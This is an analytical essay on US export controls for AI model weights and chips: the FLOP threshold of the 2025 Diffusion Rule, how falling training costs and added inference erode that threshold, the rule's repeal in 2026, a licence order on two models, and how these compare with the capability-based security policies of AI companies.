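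Cheap copying, the other half of the cost gap, appears in a warning to cloud companies. In AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a policy database's unofficial copy of the regulations, the US Bureau of Industry and Security told them that weights "due to their digital nature" might well go to a forbidden destination without a licence. The same rule limited where companies could build large clusters of AI chips. It was meant to make it hard for foreign actors both to copy a leading model and to build one.

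The bureau created a new category of controlled goods, 4E091, for the weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the bureau estimated that fewer than five models in the world qualified. Exporting their weights required a licence for every destination. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 close allies could use a conditional exception, but the bureau would by default refuse licences to everyone else. The rule also covered weights that foreigners had trained on American chips, including fine-tuned or compressed versions.

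The rule exempted open-weight models. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) attributes this to the government's view at the time of their risks and benefits. Oddly, an American company could not have sent a covered model's weights to a customer in Brazil without a licence it would probably not get, but it could have published the same weights for anyone to download.

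Data centres abroad that held covered weights had to meet security conditions, one of which used the size of the file as a defence. Operators had to calculate how fast data could leave through every interface that touched the weights, and cap the rate. If someone could still extract the weights within six months under the cap, the interface could offer only a narrow service such as answering questions. Extracting a file the size of Kimi K3's download in six months would require about 8.5 gigabytes a day. Public models have recently taken about six months to catch up.

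The rule left open one cheap way to copy a model's abilities, distillation, because it did not prohibit selling answers from a covered model. Several Chinese companies were using distillation by then.

### A threshold that moved with public models

In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security promised not to control a closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if its training had exceeded the initial threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. This exemption follows the same reasoning as Banerjee's argument about theft, that there is little point in guarding a file when anyone can download its equal.

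xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule, if enforced, would have covered it from its release in July 2025. Under the announcement's version of the rule, the exemption would have ended control of its weights within seven months, when Moonshot AI published the equally capable Kimi K2.5.

The regulation is harder to apply because it expressed the exemption in FLOP. It exempted any model trained with fewer operations than someone would need to train a model that matches the best published one on widely used benchmarks, but it did not specify whose training methods count. With xAI's methods, matching Kimi K2.5 takes about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts Grok 4 right at the threshold. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and under that threshold Grok 4 would have stayed controlled even though an equally capable model was already public. Companies would have needed to ask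 the bureau to confirm that a model was exempt, which the rule allowed.

The threshold also moved only in response to published models. The control would still have applied to a model even if a rival state had privately trained its equal and so had nothing to gain from stealing it.

### Training computation as a stand-in for danger

FLOP counts appeal to regulators because a developer knows the number before it finishes a model, whereas dangerous abilities show up only in testing, sometimes months later. But a FLOP count measures how much computation a developer used, so it tracks danger only until someone learns to get the same abilities with less computation.

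If the threshold stays at 10²⁶ and the computation needed to match a given model falls by a constant factor f each year, a developer can build an equal model below the threshold after log(C/10²⁶) / log(f) years, where C is the computation used to train the original. The table uses f = 3, the cautious estimate from the study of 231 language models, and f = 16, the median that Scher drew from record-holders.

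| Computation used for the original | Equal model falls below 10²⁶ at 3-fold a year | At 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | at once | at once |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 8 months | 3 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (about Grok 4) | 18 months | 7 months |
| 10²⁷ | 25 months | 10 months |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 43 months | 17 months |

Kimi K2.5 beat even the faster column, with about a seventeenth of the threshold, though Grok 4 was unusually easy to match.

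A regulator could lower the threshold to keep covering models as capable as those that 10²⁶ FLOP could train at the start. After two years, the threshold would have to be about 10²⁵ FLOP at the threefold rate, or 4 × 10²³ at the 16-fold rate. Under Denain and Wu's middle assumptions about chip speed and price, training runs of those sizes cost roughly $28 million and $1 million. The first threshold would cover many ordinary companies, and the second would cover a good number of universities.

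The bureau meant to raise the threshold over time. Sidley notes that it chose 10²⁶ FLOP to match the computation behind the most advanced AI and planned to adjust the figure as the technology developed, possibly within the year. That makes sense if the purpose is to protect an American lead, since a lead is measured at the frontier. It doesn't fit well with the concern about weapons in the preamble because, as Nevo pointed out, a model doesn't become less dangerous when a newer one replaces it. The preamble's example was a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, and such a specialised model would probably take far less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

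### Getting past the threshold with inference

Ord has a different objection, which would hold even if training methods stopped improving. The threshold counts the computation used to train a model, but a user can add more afterwards by letting the model work longer on each question. His rule of thumb is that ten times the inference improves a model about as much as five times the pre-training, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run at 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with almost 10²⁷ FLOP.

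The rule of thumb can also be used in reverse to estimate the cost of evading the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 27 times the normal inference to perform like one at the threshold, and a model trained with 10²⁴ needs about 720 times. A hundred harmful tasks that cost $50 at ordinary settings would cost $36,000 at 720 times the inference. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company could have exported the weights of either model without a licence, and the customer could have run the extra inference.

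Ord doubted that regulators could fix this by adding inference to the count. Thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, and a count that included inference would depend on how someone used the model. He suggested keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. He admitted that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. The lower threshold would now also cover nearly every serious language model, since training models to reason at length has become routine.

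The objection matters more for some dangers than for others. Ord expects extra inference to help most where someone can check an answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. Hacking is similar, because an attack on a test machine either works or fails and the model can try again. Help with a biological weapon is much harder to check without a laboratory, so a training threshold is probably less effective against cyberattacks than against pathogens. The gains from heavy inference also plateau, which protects the threshold somewhat, though Ord thought in early 2025 that OpenAI's deep research tool might already outperform a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while technically staying below the threshold.

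### Repeal, and an order about two models

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Three days before the deadline, the bureau announced that it would withdraw the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. Industry and allied governments had protested, mostly about the limits on chips. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half.

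Meanwhile, the Commerce Department restricted two models directly. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. R Street's *Model Panic*, which opposes such controls, says the models were down for 18 days and argues that the outage helped Chinese developers of open-weight models. The government later lifted the order.

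The June order named specific models, so it didn't need a FLOP threshold, and it covered access to them rather than possession of their weights. This departed from the bureau's long-held position that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American servers but can't download it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces that position through several advisory opinions. The order was irrelevant to preventing theft, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without logging in to the company's service.

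The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and notes that the government never enforced the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that category 4E091 is gone. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that the repeal also deleted the licence requirement for weights, the rule about weights made abroad, the warning to cloud companies and the definition of "model weights".

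No general American export control on weights has replaced them. The Commerce Department can presumably still require a particular company to get a licence, as it did in June. The White House also finalised a voluntary review of new models in 2026, but the review excludes open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

### Controlling the chips that build the weights

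The rule that repealed the weight control also tightened the control on chips. American rules already kept advanced chips from Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. The bureau had said in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. Anyone who ships advanced chips abroad now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts serving such a customer, and one that was already doing so must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue.

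"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A company renting just under that amount would need about a year for a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, on Denain and Wu's middle assumptions, and decades for one the size of Grok 4's.

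This line weakens over time in the same way as the 10²⁶ threshold. If the computation needed to match Kimi K2.5 falls threefold in a year, 760 H100s could match it in four months, and if it falls 16-fold, in about three weeks. A company could also rent from several providers and stay below the line with each. The bureau partly anticipated this by adding together data centres that share work over a network, but such renting would be hard to detect when the providers don't know about one another. The rule is written for exports, so it seems not to cover chips inside the United States, a gap Sidley pointed out in 2025.

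The weight control raises the cost of stealing a model's weights, while the chip rule raises the cost of reproducing the model. For a company that cannot get the chips at any price, the cost of reproduction rises without limit. The chip rule also makes stolen or downloaded weights less useful on a large scale, and the bureau justifies it by the chips' use in running advanced models as well as training them.

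*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources on the plans of Moonshot AI, which publishes its weights. They say the company expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its foreign computing power. If Moonshot now releases a major model about every six months, its newest one is three months old on average, and yearly releases would raise that to six months. The public would then be about three months further behind, provided that each release still came as close to the frontier as before and no competitor filled the gap. Both the bureau and Moonshot have reasons to describe the effect as large, and a total loss of access is the worst case, because the bureau will judge licence applications one by one.

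### Company rules that look at ability

The leading American companies based their security requirements on what a model could do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its 2025 versions, required stronger protection for weights once a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or could do the work of a junior researcher at the company. Anthropic applied that protection to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. Computation had a smaller role in the policy. A fourfold increase in effective training computation was one of the signals that a model needed new tests, and the results determined how well the company had to guard it.

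OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 worked similarly. It tracked ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI, and required stronger security when a model reached the level it called "High" in any of them. Neither company based its trigger on the model's cost. This avoids the problem with FLOP thresholds, because a cheap model with a dangerous ability gets the same protection as an expensive one. But the approach depends on tests that measure these abilities accurately.

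Both documents also covered the case where a competitor reaches the same capability with weaker protection. Anthropic wrote that it might then lower its own required safeguards, because it would be adding little to the danger, and that it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if doing so did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, it announced the change, and it stayed more protective than the competitor. If the competitor has published its weights, almost any security would meet the last condition, because the competitor's weights are no longer protected.

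These clauses follow the same reasoning as the Diffusion Rule's exemption for models that the public can already match, but they leave more to judgement. They also depend on particular dangerous abilities, which suits the purpose better than the rule's general benchmarks, because a public model may equal a closed one at writing software and still lag far behind it in biology. Both companies have been revising their safety rules since, so the 2025 clauses may have changed.

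Anthropic does not seem to have relaxed much in practice. In its August 2026 risk report, it still judged its security by what every model at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 needs. By then Opus 4 was 15 months old, and open-weight models had matched much newer versions of Claude on some hacking tests. Keeping the old threshold adds little expense, because the same data centres hold Anthropic's newest weights, which need the protection anyway.

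### What export controls can do after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after a developer has published its weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". Of the controls the government has tried, the one on chips is the strongest candidate, but its effect depends on the scale of use. It can hinder a company that wants to serve a published model to millions of people, but not someone with a few harmful projects, who needs only about 20 H100s, far below the control's threshold.

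Export controls can also affect future models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought in July that the American government was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. This would make their future models more expensive to build, but the models they had already published would remain available.

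Preventing publication would do more, but Washington cannot order a Chinese company to keep its weights private. Beijing can, and Uren reported that it was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Beijing would have to act quickly. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that the company released the weights eleven days later.
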